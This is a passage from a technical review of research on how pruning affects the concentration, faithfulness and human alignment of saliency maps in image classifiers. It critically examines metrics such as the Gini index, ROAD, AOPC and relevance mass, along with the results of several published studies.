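The first fraction is a pixel's share of the total score. The second is a multiplier that shrinks as the pixel's rank rises, so the sum is small when the highest-scoring pixels have most of the total. With four pixels, the multipliers are 0.875, 0.625, 0.375 and 0.125. The scores (1, 1, 2, 6) have shares of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, so the sum is 0.0875 + 0.0625 + 0.075 + 0.075 = 0.3, and the index is 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4.

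| Scores | Sum | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 1, 2, 6) | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.125 | 0.75 |

The maximum is $1 - 1/d$, which is 0.75 for four pixels and 0.99998 for an image of 224 × 224 pixels.

*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) checked fifteen measures of how concentrated a set of numbers is against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. One criterion is that multiplying every score by the same number changes nothing, so a smaller gradient norm alone can't raise the index. Another is that extra zeros raise it. For example, adding four zeros to (1, 1, 2, 6) raises the index from 0.4 to 0.7. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of zero, so dark images will tend to have a high index regardless of the network. Comparisons across datasets or explanation methods therefore mean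 little. It is much fairer to compare the same method on the same images before and after pruning.

The index also doesn't depend on where the scores are. A map that marks a parachute's canopy has the same index as a map with the same scores scattered over the sky.

### How large a change to expect

In *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018) measured the Gini index of saliency maps on three sets of small images (handwritten digits, items of clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs). Adversarial training raised the average index by 0.06 to 0.08, while ordinary training with an L1 penalty raised it by only 0.003 to 0.022. The L1 penalty is fairly similar to magnitude pruning, because it adds the absolute size of the weights to the loss and so pushes many of them towards zero.

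The L1 penalty worked much better in models with a single layer. There, the Integrated Gradients score of an input is proportional to its weight times its distance from the baseline, so an input with a weight of zero gets a score of zero. On two tabular datasets, the penalty raised the index by 0.06 and 0.15, while adversarial training raised it by 0.06 and 0.17. In a deep network, a pixel has so many paths to the output that zero weights seldom give it a score of zero. Chalasani and colleagues conclude that the concentration gained by adversarial training in deep networks is "not necessarily related to sparseness of weights". Their results suggest that pruning an image classifier might concentrate its maps slightly, but give no reason to expect a large effect.

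### Testing faithfulness by removing pixels

If a map ranks the pixels correctly, removing the top ones should quickly ruin the network's predictions. ROAD comes from Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, and tests this in five steps:

1. Compute a saliency map for each test image and rank the pixels by score.
2. Remove a share of the pixels, such as 10%, starting with the most relevant.
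3. Fill each gap with an estimate from the surrounding pixels.
4. Run the network on the altered images and record its accuracy.
5. Repeat with a larger share.

The result is a curve of accuracy against the share of pixels removed, and a steeper fall counts as higher faithfulness. The test can also remove the least relevant pixels first, in which case accuracy should stay high for as long as possible if the map is faithful.

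The estimate in step 3, which Rong and colleagues call noisy linear imputation, is a weighted average of the eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each. If the direct neighbours are all 0.9 and the diagonal ones all 0.6, the missing pixel becomes 4 × 0.9/6 + 4 × 0.6/12 = 0.8. When some neighbours are missing too, each missing pixel contributes one equation, and the method solves the equations together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network can't learn to spot the filled pixels by their exact averages.

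The older deletion test sets the removed pixels to a fixed value such as black or grey, while the older insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the highest-ranked pixels. Both give the network images unlike any in its training data, so its accuracy might fall because the images are unfamiliar, even if the missing pixels didn't matter.

Remove and Retrain (ROAR) deals with this by training a new classifier on the altered images at every removal level. This is slow, and the shape of the gaps can reveal the class. If the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of the image, a good map marks the object, the test deletes it, and the new classifier gets the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score. Rong and colleagues showed that this can matter on real images by training a ResNet-18 only on the black-and-white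 masks of removed pixels from CIFAR-10. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on the full images.

ROAD's less conspicuous filling makes the shape of the removed area harder to detect and retraining largely unnecessary. Rong and colleagues ranked eight explanation methods twice, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant. With fixed-value filling and no retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.01. ROAD's noisy linear imputation raised it to 0.58. When the most relevant pixels were removed first, the rankings with and without retraining had a correlation of 0.84. Testing one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

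A common way to reduce the curve to one number is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), from Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*. It is the average drop from the starting value. If $a_k$ is the accuracy after removal step $k$ and there are $L$ steps,

$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{k=0}^{L} (a_0 - a_k)$$

If accuracy falls from 84% to 74%, 64% and 54%, the drops are 0, 10, 20 and 30 points, and the AOPC is their average, 15 points. Samek and colleagues applied the same calculation to the network's score for the predicted class instead of accuracy.

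### The ImageNette study

Suwal and colleagues pruned their ImageNette network, a ResNet-18, over several rounds until 70% of the weights were gone. After each round, they reset the surviving weights to their random starting values and trained again. Accuracy hardly changed:

| Weights removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 84.15% |
| 10% | 83.08% |
| 20% | 84.31% |
| 30% | 85.58% |
| 50% | 84.99% |
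| 70% | 83.99% |

The network with 30% of its weights removed was the most accurate, 1.4 points above the unpruned one, and the network with 10% removed was the least accurate. The paper gives one figure per pruning level and no spread over repeated runs, so differences this small may be due to chance. Since accuracy was stable, any changes in the saliency maps can't be just a side effect of a much worse classifier.

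Each round restarted training from the same initial values, so the study compares six separately trained networks. Even two unpruned networks trained separately would give somewhat different maps. Suwal and colleagues don't report how much such maps differ, so small changes between pruning levels are hard to interpret.

The Gini index rose with pruning for both explanation methods, peaking near 10% for Vanilla Gradients and near 20% for Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients maps were more concentrated at every pruning level. Suwal and colleagues describe the effect of further pruning inconsistently. In the results, they write that the improvements "plateau". In the abstract, including the version published with the NeurIPS conference in 2025, they write that aggressive pruning reduces concentration, and in the appendix they mention a "sparsity drop" at 50–70%. Both descriptions could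 fit a curve that declines slightly from its peak but stays above the unpruned level. However, if concentration drops rather than plateaus, heavy pruning might not preserve the gain.

The size of the gain is also unclear, since the paper plots the index without listing its values. A peak as early as 10% is a little odd, because if removing weights concentrates the maps, removing more should concentrate them further, at least until accuracy suffers. The network at the Vanilla Gradients peak was the least accurate of the six. Without repeated runs, it's hard to rule out that the peak's exact position is due to chance.

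Suwal and colleagues measured faithfulness with ROAD, removing the most relevant pixels first, and summarised the curves with the AOPC. (The appendix expands ROAD as "Remove and Retrain", which is ROAR's name, but the procedure in it involves no retraining. The main text describes the curves as accuracy and the appendix as the probability of the correct class, so the unit of the AOPC is uncertain.) The two explanation methods gave quite different results:

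| | Vanilla Gradients | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Highest concentration | near 10% removed | near 20% removed |
| Faithfulness at 10–20% removed | clearly above the unpruned network | about the same as the unpruned network |
| Highest faithfulness | 20% removed | 50–70% removed |
| Clearest maps, judged by eye | up to 30% removed | 10–30% removed |

The Vanilla Gradients results fit the paper's conclusion that moderate pruning makes maps more concentrated and more faithful. Faithfulness peaked at 20%, then stayed level or fell slightly, but remained above that of the unpruned network.

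Suwal and colleagues write in their abstract that light-to-moderate pruning improves faithfulness in general, but their Integrated Gradients results don't fit that claim. The Integrated Gradients maps were most concentrated at 20% pruning, where faithfulness had not improved and the early part of the ROAD curve was sometimes slightly shallower than before pruning. Faithfulness improved only beyond 30% and was highest under the heaviest pruning. In the results, Suwal and colleagues call the gains "method-dependent".

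The Integrated Gradients maps looked worst at the pruning levels where their faithfulness scores were highest. In all three of the paper's examples (a church, a springer spaniel and a parachute), the pruned network's maps became noisier again at 50–70% pruning, with more attribution on the background. (The Vanilla Gradients maps of the spaniel were noisy at every level.) The heavily pruned networks may have relied more on the background, in which case the noisier maps were accurate. The parachute concepts from the same networks also contained more background from 30% pruning onwards. But the faithfulness scores could also have been high because heavily pruned networks are less robust to missing pixels, regardless of how accurate the maps are.

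### The traffic-sign study

In the traffic-sign study, Suwal and colleagues pruned far less but compared more ways of pruning. They trained VGG-16 networks on two datasets, LISA and GTSRB. LISA contains 7,855 American signs of 47 types, filmed from a moving car, and some are only 6 × 6 pixels. GTSRB has more than 50,000 images of German signs in 43 classes.

They removed individual weights within each layer (19% in total), individual weights across the whole network (20%), or whole structures such as filters (10%). They chose the lower rate for structured pruning because it reduced accuracy more. They applied each method before any training, after training without fine-tuning, and after training with 50 passes of fine-tuning. This gave nine pruned networks per dataset, and they drew saliency maps with Vanilla Gradients, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. The table shows the results for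 LISA. The last column gives the change in the Gini index from the unpruned network, as a range where the three explanation methods differ.

| What they removed | When | Accuracy | Change in Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 97.6% | – |
| Weights, per layer | Before training | 94.5% | −0.05 to −0.04 |
| Weights, global | Before training | 93.9% | −0.06 to −0.05 |
| Structures | Before training | 91.3% | −0.25 to −0.21 |
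| Weights, per layer | After, no fine-tuning | 94.8% | 0.00 |
| Weights, global | After, no fine-tuning | 94.7% | 0.00 |
| Structures | After, no fine-tuning | 93.8% | 0.00 |
| Weights, per layer | After, fine-tuned | 95.3% | 0.00 |
| Weights, global | After, fine-tuned | 95.4% | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Structures | After, fine-tuned | 94.9% | −0.01 to 0.00 |

Pruning after training had practically no effect on concentration, while pruning before training made the maps more diffuse. Structured pruning before training lowered the concentration index by up to 0.25, about three times the gain that Chalasani and colleagues obtained from adversarial training. The pattern was the same but weaker on the German signs, where removing single weights left the index unchanged to two decimal places and removing structures before training lowered it by 0.02 to 0.04. For a ResNet-18 trained on LISA, the changes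 ranged from −0.02 to 0.03.

These figures contradict parts of the paper's text. Suwal and colleagues list higher concentration among the benefits of pruning and describe the maps of networks pruned before training as "much sparser" than those of adversarially trained networks. On LISA, however, adversarial training lowered the index by 0.03 to 0.05, while pruning before training lowered it by 0.04 to 0.25. The pruned networks' maps were therefore no more concentrated than those of the adversarially trained networks, and after structured pruning they were much less concentrated.

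Suwal and colleagues acknowledge part of this mismatch. They write that pruning does not necessarily make the scores more concentrated but shifts them to relevant places, such as the outline of the pedestrian on a crossing sign. That is possible, because the Gini index does not depend on where the scores are. But it replaces a claim about concentration with one about location, and the only support for it is how a few example maps look. They warn in the same paper that such visual judgements are biased.

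Their evidence for better faithfulness comes from ROAD curves, which they compare by steepness without calculating the AOPC. For VGG-16 on LISA, nearly all the pruned networks lost accuracy faster than the unpruned one as the top pixels were removed. With Vanilla Gradients, the exception was the network that underwent structured pruning before training, and the gap was clearest over the first 40% of pixels. With Integrated Gradients, the network with global pruning and fine-tuning had the steepest curve. With SmoothGrad, the three networks pruned before training lost accuracy fastest.

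The SmoothGrad result fits poorly with Suwal and colleagues' suggestion that the unpruned network's maps were less faithful partly because they were noisier. The networks with the steepest SmoothGrad curves had the least concentrated SmoothGrad maps, with Gini indices 0.05 to 0.21 below the unpruned network's. If steeper curves indicate more faithful maps, the more faithful maps here were more diffuse.

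The improvement also did not extend to the German signs, where the unpruned network's curve overlapped with those of the pruned networks for all three explanation methods. The paper describes the results as consistent across the two datasets, but the main similarity is that adversarial training performed poorly on VGG-16 in both.

The most striking curve came from the unpruned ResNet-18 on LISA, whose accuracy barely fell as the pixels its saliency maps ranked most important were removed. Suwal and colleagues conclude that its maps were unfaithful. But its accuracy might have held up just as well if any other set of pixels had been removed, in which case the flat curve would show that the network was robust and would be very weak evidence about the maps.

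The two studies aren't independent confirmation of each other because they have four authors in common, use the same metrics and were both funded by Toyota InfoTech Labs, where one of the authors works. No other group appears to have repeated either experiment.

### A better map or a more fragile network

A ROAD curve depends on both the map and the network. When Rong and colleagues validated the test, they compared explanation methods on the same network, so any weakness of the network affected all the methods alike. Suwal and colleagues instead kept the method fixed and changed the network. A steeper curve could mean that the map has improved, or that the pruned network is more sensitive to missing or badly filled pixels. The second possibility is serious because Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) found in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* that pruned networks are more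 sensitive to corrupted images.

Pruning can raise a saliency map's AOPC without making the map more faithful. Suppose an unpruned network recognises a church from either a spire or a door, while the pruned network needs both. The score is 1 if the network recognises the church and 0 if it doesn't. Removing the two features one at a time gives the unpruned network scores of 1, 1 and 0, for an AOPC of 0.33. The pruned network gets 1, 0 and 0, for an AOPC of 0.67. The order of removal makes no difference, so every possible map gets 0.33 on the unpruned network and 0.67 on the pruned one.

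*Normalized AOPC* (2024) makes the same point with its own toy models. The lowest and highest scores that any ranking can reach depend on how the network works, so comparing raw AOPC values across networks can lead to wrong conclusions. According to the paper, this puts the findings of many influential studies in doubt. It proposes normalising each score by the lowest and highest scores possible for that network, although this takes a lot of computing.

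A safeguard that takes less compute is to remove pixels in random order as well. The random curve shows how much accuracy each network loses from missing pixels regardless of the map, so only the gap between the two curves can be attributed to the map. In the following invented example, both networks start at 84% accuracy.

| | 0% of pixels removed | 10% | 20% | 30% | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
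| Unpruned, most relevant first | 84% | 74% | 64% | 54% | 15 |
| Unpruned, random order | 84% | 82% | 80% | 78% | 3 |
| Pruned, most relevant first | 84% | 64% | 50% | 38% | 25 |
| Pruned, random order | 84% | 72% | 62% | 54% | 16 |

Pruning raises the AOPC of the saliency curve from 15 to 25, but it also raises the AOPC of random removal from 3 to 16. The map's advantage over random removal therefore falls from 12 points to 9, so the map has become slightly less informative. The saliency curves alone would suggest that the maps had become much more faithful, because they can't distinguish this case from one in which the random AOPC stayed at 3. In that case the advantage would have grown to 22 points, which would be a real improvement.

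Neither study by Suwal and colleagues describes a random-removal baseline, although Samek and colleagues had already plotted their scores relative to random order in 2015. On one collection of scene photographs, Samek and colleagues found that maps made from plain gradients did worse than a random ranking, which the raw scores alone would not have revealed.

Random order is an imperfect baseline for ROAD, which fills in removed pixels from their neighbours. Scattered pixels are easy to fill in because most of their neighbours remain, but pixels in the middle of a compact gap have none left. A map that marks one compact region will therefore tend to give a steeper curve than random order, even if it marks the wrong region. A stricter comparison would rank each image's pixels using another image's map, which has a similar shape but usually the wrong position.

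Running ROAD in reverse, with the least relevant pixels removed first, would also help distinguish a better map from a more fragile network. A better map should make accuracy fall faster when the most relevant pixels are removed first and more slowly when the least relevant are. A more fragile network should lose accuracy faster in both cases. In the church example, suppose both maps rank the spire above the door. If the door is removed first, the unpruned network still recognises the church and the pruned one doesn't, so the pruned network looks worse in this order. Suwal and colleagues report only the curves with the most relevant pixels removed first.

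Tests can disagree like this even on a single network. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) compares a test that deletes the marked features with one that keeps only those features, and proves that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims about the network, so a study has to justify its choice of test. The pruning studies could test whether a map marks the pixels the network needs or whether it marks pixels that are enough on their own. Pruning could easily affect the two results differently, because a network that has lost its redundant pathways may need more of the image to reach the same answer.

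Higher starting accuracy can't explain the pruned networks' steeper curves. A network that starts with higher accuracy can lose more accuracy, which tends to inflate its AOPC, but every pruned VGG-16 started two to six points below the unpruned one on LISA, and the starting accuracies were nearly equal on ImageNette. The remaining explanations are better maps, greater fragility, or both. The missing curves would probably take little work to produce, since ROAD needs no retraining and Suwal and colleagues have published the code for both studies.

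## Whether pruned networks attend to what people find relevant

The Gini index and ROAD use no human data, so a saliency map can be concentrated and faithful by these measures and still mark pixels that no person would consider relevant. Showing that moderate pruning sharpens maps towards what people find relevant requires human data, and researchers have used very different kinds.

### Four meanings of "human-aligned"

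Some researchers count a map as aligned if its score falls on the object that annotators outlined. Park and colleagues did this by comparing Grad-CAM maps with hand-drawn outlines, and Cassano and colleagues did it with their pruned ResNets. This method relies on people to decide what to outline but doesn't require anyone to look at the maps.

Another approach is to show people the maps and have them choose the more reasonable of two, or try to name an object from the part of the image that a map marks as important. *Less is More* (Weber, Merkle and colleagues, 2023) did both with a pruned VGG-16. A journal version with the same title appeared in IEEE Access (Merkle, Weber and colleagues, 2025).

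A map could also count as aligned if it matches where people look or click in the image. This is perhaps the most literal reading of "attending to what people find relevant".

Finally, alignment can refer to the network's answers instead of its maps, which is how Cassano and colleagues use "human alignment". People recognise objects in silhouettes, in false colours and through heavy noise, and a network that also does so may rely on similar features.

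| Meaning of "human-aligned" | Typical measure | Studies of pruned classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The map falls on the labelled object | Overlap with an outline | Park and colleagues; Cassano and colleagues |
| People prefer the map or can use it | Ratings; naming the object from the marked pixels | Weber and colleagues |
| The map matches where people look or click | Comparison with recorded gaze | None found |
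| The network copes with distorted images as people do | Accuracy on distorted images | Cassano and colleagues |

Object outlines, viewers' attention and raters' preferences can easily disagree. In a photograph of a parachutist, the outline covers the canopy, viewers may look at the person hanging below it, and a rater may prefer the tidier map. The title of Suwal and colleagues' ImageNette study is a question about "cognitively aligned attention", but neither of their metrics uses human data, and they judged by eye how sensible the maps looked.

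### Recorded human attention

Researchers compare a map with human gaze by using an eye tracker to record fixations, the points where viewers' eyes rest. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) makes this comparison for vision transformers, using five standard scores. One of them, normalised scanpath saliency, rescales the network's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages the values at the fixated points. For a map with the values 1, 1, 1 and 5, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1.73. A fixation on the highest pixel scores (5 − 2)/1.73 = 1.73, and one on any other pixel scores −0.58. Random fixations would score 0 on average.

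A search found no study comparing what pruned image classifiers attend to with what people find relevant. The closest match, *Faster gaze prediction with dense networks and Fisher pruning* (2018), prunes networks built to predict where people look, so it provides no evidence about what an ordinary classifier relies on.

Matching human gaze more closely might not improve a classifier. Lai, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding More about Human and Machine Attention in Deep Neural Networks*, found that networks performed better on attention-driven tasks when their attention was closer to people's, but that the result varied from case to case on higher-level vision tasks.

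### Relevance mass and relevance rank

Most measurements of alignment after pruning are based on overlap with outlined objects. Cassano and colleagues use two scores introduced in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020). Both compare a map with an object mask, the set of pixels that belong to the object.

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the map's total score that lies on the object. With $R_p$ for the score of pixel $p$ and $T$ for the object mask,

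$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{\sum_{p \in T} R_p}{\sum_{p} R_p}$$

Relevance rank accuracy ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. If the object has $K$ pixels, it takes the $K$ highest-scoring pixels of the image, $P_K$, and gives the share of them that lie on the object:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_K \cap T|}{K}$$

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose an image has eight pixels and the object covers three of them.

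| Map | Scores on the object | Scores on the background | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 9/20 = 0.45 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| B | 12, 2, 1 | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 | 15/26 = 0.58 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| C | 4, 4, 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12/27 = 0.44 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
| Uniform | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3/8 = 0.375 | 0.375 on average |

Map B differs from map A only in its brightest pixel, which raises its mass accuracy but not its rank accuracy. Map C ranks the pixels perfectly but has lower mass accuracy because its scores are nearly even.

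The uniform map contains no information but still scores 0.375, because the object covers three eighths of the image. A score is therefore hard to judge without knowing how large the objects are. A blob in the middle of every image would often score higher, because photographers tend to centre their subjects. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre does well on point accuracy, one of the measures Park and colleagues used.

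### Why overlap is not faithfulness

If a network recognises parachutes by the blue sky around them, a faithful map will mark the sky and have a mass accuracy close to zero. An unfaithful map that outlines the canopy would score much better. Faithfulness tests such as ROAD measure whether a map marks what the network uses, rather than how well it overlaps the object.

Arras and colleagues avoided this problem by using computer-generated images of coloured shapes on a plain grey surface. The network answers questions about the shapes, such as what material a particular sphere is made of. The background contains no information, so a network that answers reliably must be using the shapes. A network that classifies photographs may instead rely on the background. Arras and colleagues cite classifiers that fail to recognise a cow on a beach, and others that report a herd of sheep in an empty green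 landscape. They conclude that evaluations based on object location are not reliable for classifiers trained on ImageNet.

Cassano and colleagues apply the two scores to this kind of classifier, so any change in the scores is ambiguous. If pruning lowers the overlap, the network may have started to use more of the background, which the map correctly shows. Or the network may still use the object, but the map has become worse at showing it. A faithfulness test on the same networks would help to separate the two cases, but Cassano and colleagues didn't run one. Suwal and colleagues measured faithfulness but not overlap.

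### ResNets pruned on ImageNet

Cassano and colleagues released their study in July 2025 and published it through ICIAP, an image analysis conference. They trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet and pruned them with learning-rate rewinding until almost no weights were left. At each pruning level, they computed saliency maps with Grad-CAM, Guided Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients and scored them against the object masks in PASCAL VOC 2012, which Park and colleagues had also used.

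For both ResNets, mass and rank accuracy stayed fairly level under light pruning, then held steady or rose as pruning became heavier and classification accuracy fell. The paper also reports a sweet spot for each network, where accuracy and the interpretability scores all exceed those of the unpruned network, at 15% of weights removed for ResNet-18 and 25.8% for ResNet-50. Neither percentage fits the paper's pruning schedule, which removes 20% of the remaining weights per round and so reaches 20% and then 36%. These networks may have been pruned on a different schedule, or their weights may have been counted differently.

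The transformers, which process an image as a set of patches that exchange information, behaved differently. For ViT-B/32, the Integrated Gradients scores fell along with accuracy, while the scores for its attention maps stayed stable. Swin, the other transformer, had better Grad-CAM scores with 87.5% to 98.5% of its weights removed, but Cassano and colleagues treat this as a special case.

Cassano and colleagues also tested, without saliency maps, whether pruning helps a network separate objects from their surroundings. They used LOST, a method that finds objects without labels. LOST divides the image into patches and compares the network's features for each pair. It starts from the patch that correlates positively with the fewest others, assuming that background patches resemble one another. It then adds patches that correlate with this first one and draws a box around the group. The score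 is the area shared by this box and the annotators' box, divided by the total area the two cover. Boxes of 100 and 120 pixels that share 80 would score 80/140, or 0.57.

The ResNets' scores on this test barely changed with pruning, apart from a peak for ResNet-18 at 85%. These results mostly show that pruning did no harm, although the paper's introduction describes them as showing that pruning enhances object localisation in convolutional networks. They are still informative, because the features kept enough structure to separate objects from backgrounds at pruning levels where interpretability might have been expected to suffer.

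For the fourth meaning of alignment, they measured accuracy on 17 sets of distorted images, including silhouettes, altered colours, changed textures and added noise. People recognise nearly all of these images. The pruned networks generally did worse than the unpruned ones, and ResNet-50 lost more accuracy at high pruning levels than ResNet-18. However, ResNet-18 improved at some pruning levels on silhouettes, colour changes and false colours.

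The silhouette result is the most interesting of these, because a silhouette has no texture. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to recognise objects by texture, whereas people rely more on shape, so an improvement on silhouettes could mean that pruning made ResNet-18 rely more on shape. However, one of the paper's examples seems to show a growing reliance on texture. The unpruned ResNet-50 classifies a photograph of a tench, a freshwater fish, as a sturgeon. As pruning proceeds, the prediction changes to a chameleon and then to a Komodo dragon, while the network's maps increasingly emphasise the scaly skin and the pattern of a net. This is a single image from a different network, so it doesn't refute the silhouette result.

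Accuracy is also a rough measure of a network's similarity to people, because two classifiers can both get 70% of silhouettes right and fail on entirely different ones. Comparing which images the network and people get wrong would be a stronger test.

### Does pruning degrade interpretability or not?

Cassano and colleagues conclude that "pruning generally degrades interpretability". But in their results section, they report that the ResNets' scores increase or remain stable as accuracy declines, and they even suggest that pruning may make attributions clearer.

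This is probably partly because the conclusion covers all four networks, and the clearest declines were in a transformer. The example maps may also have contributed. In one, ResNet-50 keeps its correct prediction while the map gets visibly worse. For the ResNets alone, the scores support neither a general decline nor a clear improvement.

But stable or rising scores aren't obviously good news when accuracy is falling. A map that highlights only the tench's scales would have a perfect mass accuracy because it lies entirely within the fish's outline, even if it explains why the network answered "Komodo dragon". Park and colleagues avoided this problem by scoring only the maps for correct predictions. Cassano and colleagues don't mention such a restriction or specify which class the maps explain. The choice of class matters because their networks learned ImageNet's 1,000 classes, which differ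 from the 20 labelled in VOC.

This stability is a little suspicious. The researchers pruned the ResNets to nearly 100% and describe Grad-CAM's scores as consistent even at high pruning levels. If a score hardly changes while the network loses its ability to classify, the score may depend more on where objects tend to lie in photographs than on what the network has learned. The paper doesn't report scores for an untrained network or for a fixed blob in the centre of each image, either of which would show how much of the overlap arises without any learning.

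Park and colleagues found a clear decline in overlap under fairly similar conditions, with hardly any loss of ImageNet accuracy. They fine-tuned their network, while Cassano and colleagues rewound the learning rate, and the two studies also used different architectures and measures. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement, and neither group varied them one at a time. In *Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods*, Ghosh and Batmanghelich reported that Grad-CAM maps drifted towards the background, which also fits poorly with stable overlap.

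### Asking people about the maps

Weber and colleagues studied this question by collecting 37,500 answers from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. They took a VGG-16 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it further on ImageNette to 97% test accuracy, and pruned the smallest weights in each layer over several rounds. They then fine-tuned each pruned network until its accuracy stopped improving. They used compression rates of 2, 4, 8 and 32 in the human experiments and made all the maps with Grad-CAM.

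These rates apply only to the convolutional layers, because Weber and colleagues did not prune the fully connected ones. VGG-16's convolutional layers contain about 15 million of its 138 million weights. A compression rate of 2 therefore removes half of the convolutional weights but only about 5% of all the weights, although the paper describes the result as a network with half the parameters.

In a pre-study, each worker saw a photograph with its correct class and two maps, one from the unpruned network and one from a pruned network, in random order. The workers chose the more "reasonable" algorithm or called the two equal. Weber and colleagues used 500 photographs that all three networks had classified correctly, and collected five answers for each pair. The maps were either heat maps, which overlay colours on the photograph, or occlusion maps, which hide the 90% of pixels that the network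 ranked lowest. The percentages for the pruned network exclude answers that called the two equal.

| Comparison with the unpruned network | Display | Called the maps equal | Preferred the pruned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression rate 2 | Heat maps | 38.7% | 53.4% |
| Compression rate 2 | Occlusion maps | 53.7% | 55.0% |
| Compression rate 32 | Heat maps | 13.2% | 47.1% |
| Compression rate 32 | Occlusion maps | 26.4% | 45.8% |

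Workers slightly preferred the maps at rate 2 and slightly disliked those at rate 32. At rate 2, for example, 33% of heat-map answers favoured the pruned network and 29% the unpruned one. The preprint reports no significance tests. A rough calculation from its published percentages puts the four preferences 2.7 to 3.6 standard errors from an even split if every answer is independent, which would be fairly strong evidence. But five workers judged each pair and a worker could judge many pairs, so the answers aren't independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker.

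The first main experiment compared each of the rates 1 (unpruned), 2, 4 and 8 with every other, using heat maps only. That gave 3,000 pairs and 15,000 answers, on a scale from +2 (clearly more reasonable) to −2 (clearly less reasonable). A network's explainability index is its average over all the comparisons it took part in. In the second experiment, workers saw a single occlusion map and tried to name the object, choosing from the ten ImageNette classes or "I don't know / None of the above". It produced 2,500 answers per rate. (The text gives 7,500 answers in total, but five answers to each of 2,500 tasks make 12,500, which fits the overall count of 37,500.)

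| Compression rate | Convolutional weights removed | Explainability index | Named correctly | Named wrongly | Don't know / none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | −0.0168 | 85.84% | 4.36% | 9.80% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.0071 | 86.40% | 4.64% | 8.96% |
| 4 | 75% | −0.0055 | 82.08% | 5.36% | 12.56% |
| 8 | 87.5% | 0.0152 | 81.20% | 5.36% | 13.44% |
| 32 | 96.9% | Not tested | 81.32% | 4.48% | 14.20% |

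The explainability index shows practically no preference. Its standard error is about 0.014, so every value is within about 1.2 standard errors of zero. The largest gap, between the unpruned network and rate 8, is 0.032 on a scale four points wide, or roughly 1.4 standard errors. Even if these differences were real, they wouldn't support the abstract's claim that low compression rates help and high ones hurt, because the most heavily pruned network has the best value.

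An average near zero could hide strong preferences that differ from image to image, but then the workers should agree with one another about each image, and they hardly did. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09. The five answers to each pair had an average standard deviation of 1.00, only slightly below the value of around 1.05 to 1.1 expected by chance if five answers were drawn at random from the pooled results. Weber and colleagues compare the 1.00 with 1.41, which they take to indicate randomness, but 1.41 is the value when all five options receive one answer each.

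The naming experiment is more informative because its answers are either right or wrong and agreement was high (alpha = 0.76). At rate 2, workers gave 14 more correct answers out of 2,500 than for the unpruned network, a difference well within the noise. At rate 4, accuracy was 3.8 points lower than for the unpruned network, or about 3.6 standard errors if the answers were independent. Answers to the same image are correlated, which reduces that figure, but using the same photographs at every rate makes the comparison more precise, so the decline is probably real for these networks. Most of the decline came from workers not knowing what they were looking at rather than guessing wrong.

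The effect also depended on the class. For dogs, accuracy rose from 90.0% with the unpruned network to 97.2% at rate 8. For parachutes, it fell from 88.0% to 71.2% at rate 4, where more than a quarter of the answers were "don't know". Suwal and colleagues found more background in the parachute concepts of their pruned ImageNette networks. Both results could therefore reflect a shift from the canopy to the sky.

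Maps do well on the naming test when people can use them, whether or not they are faithful. For one photograph of a chainsaw, according to Weber and colleagues, the maps from the unpruned network and from rates 8 and 32 marked context such as a person's pose and a tree, while those from rates 2 and 4 marked more of the saw itself. One worker in five named the chainsaw from the unpruned network's map, four from the map at rate 2, all five at rate 4, and none at rates 8 and 32. If the networks did use the pose and the tree, the maps that people couldn't read were accurate explanations.

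Later work cites the preference for moderate pruning with more confidence than these data allow. In *A Study on the Faithfulness of Feature Attribution Explanations*, Demetriou, Sananikone and colleagues summarise the study as showing that people judge explanations from moderately pruned networks to be superior. The pre-study partly supports this, but the larger, later experiment does not. Demetriou and colleagues' own experiments, on networks that label scenes and estimate depth, tested faithfulness rather than people's judgements. Unstructured pruning barely affected faithfulness up to about 90% of weights removed, and they left tests with people to future work.

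### Could the sweet spots be chance?

Weber and colleagues also report a sweet spot at compression rate 2, where test accuracy, the explainability index and the workers' naming accuracy were all higher than for the unpruned network. Cassano and colleagues cite this result and regard their own sweet spots as confirming it. But a study that tests many pruning levels is likely to find one that looks better than the unpruned network, even if pruning has no effect.

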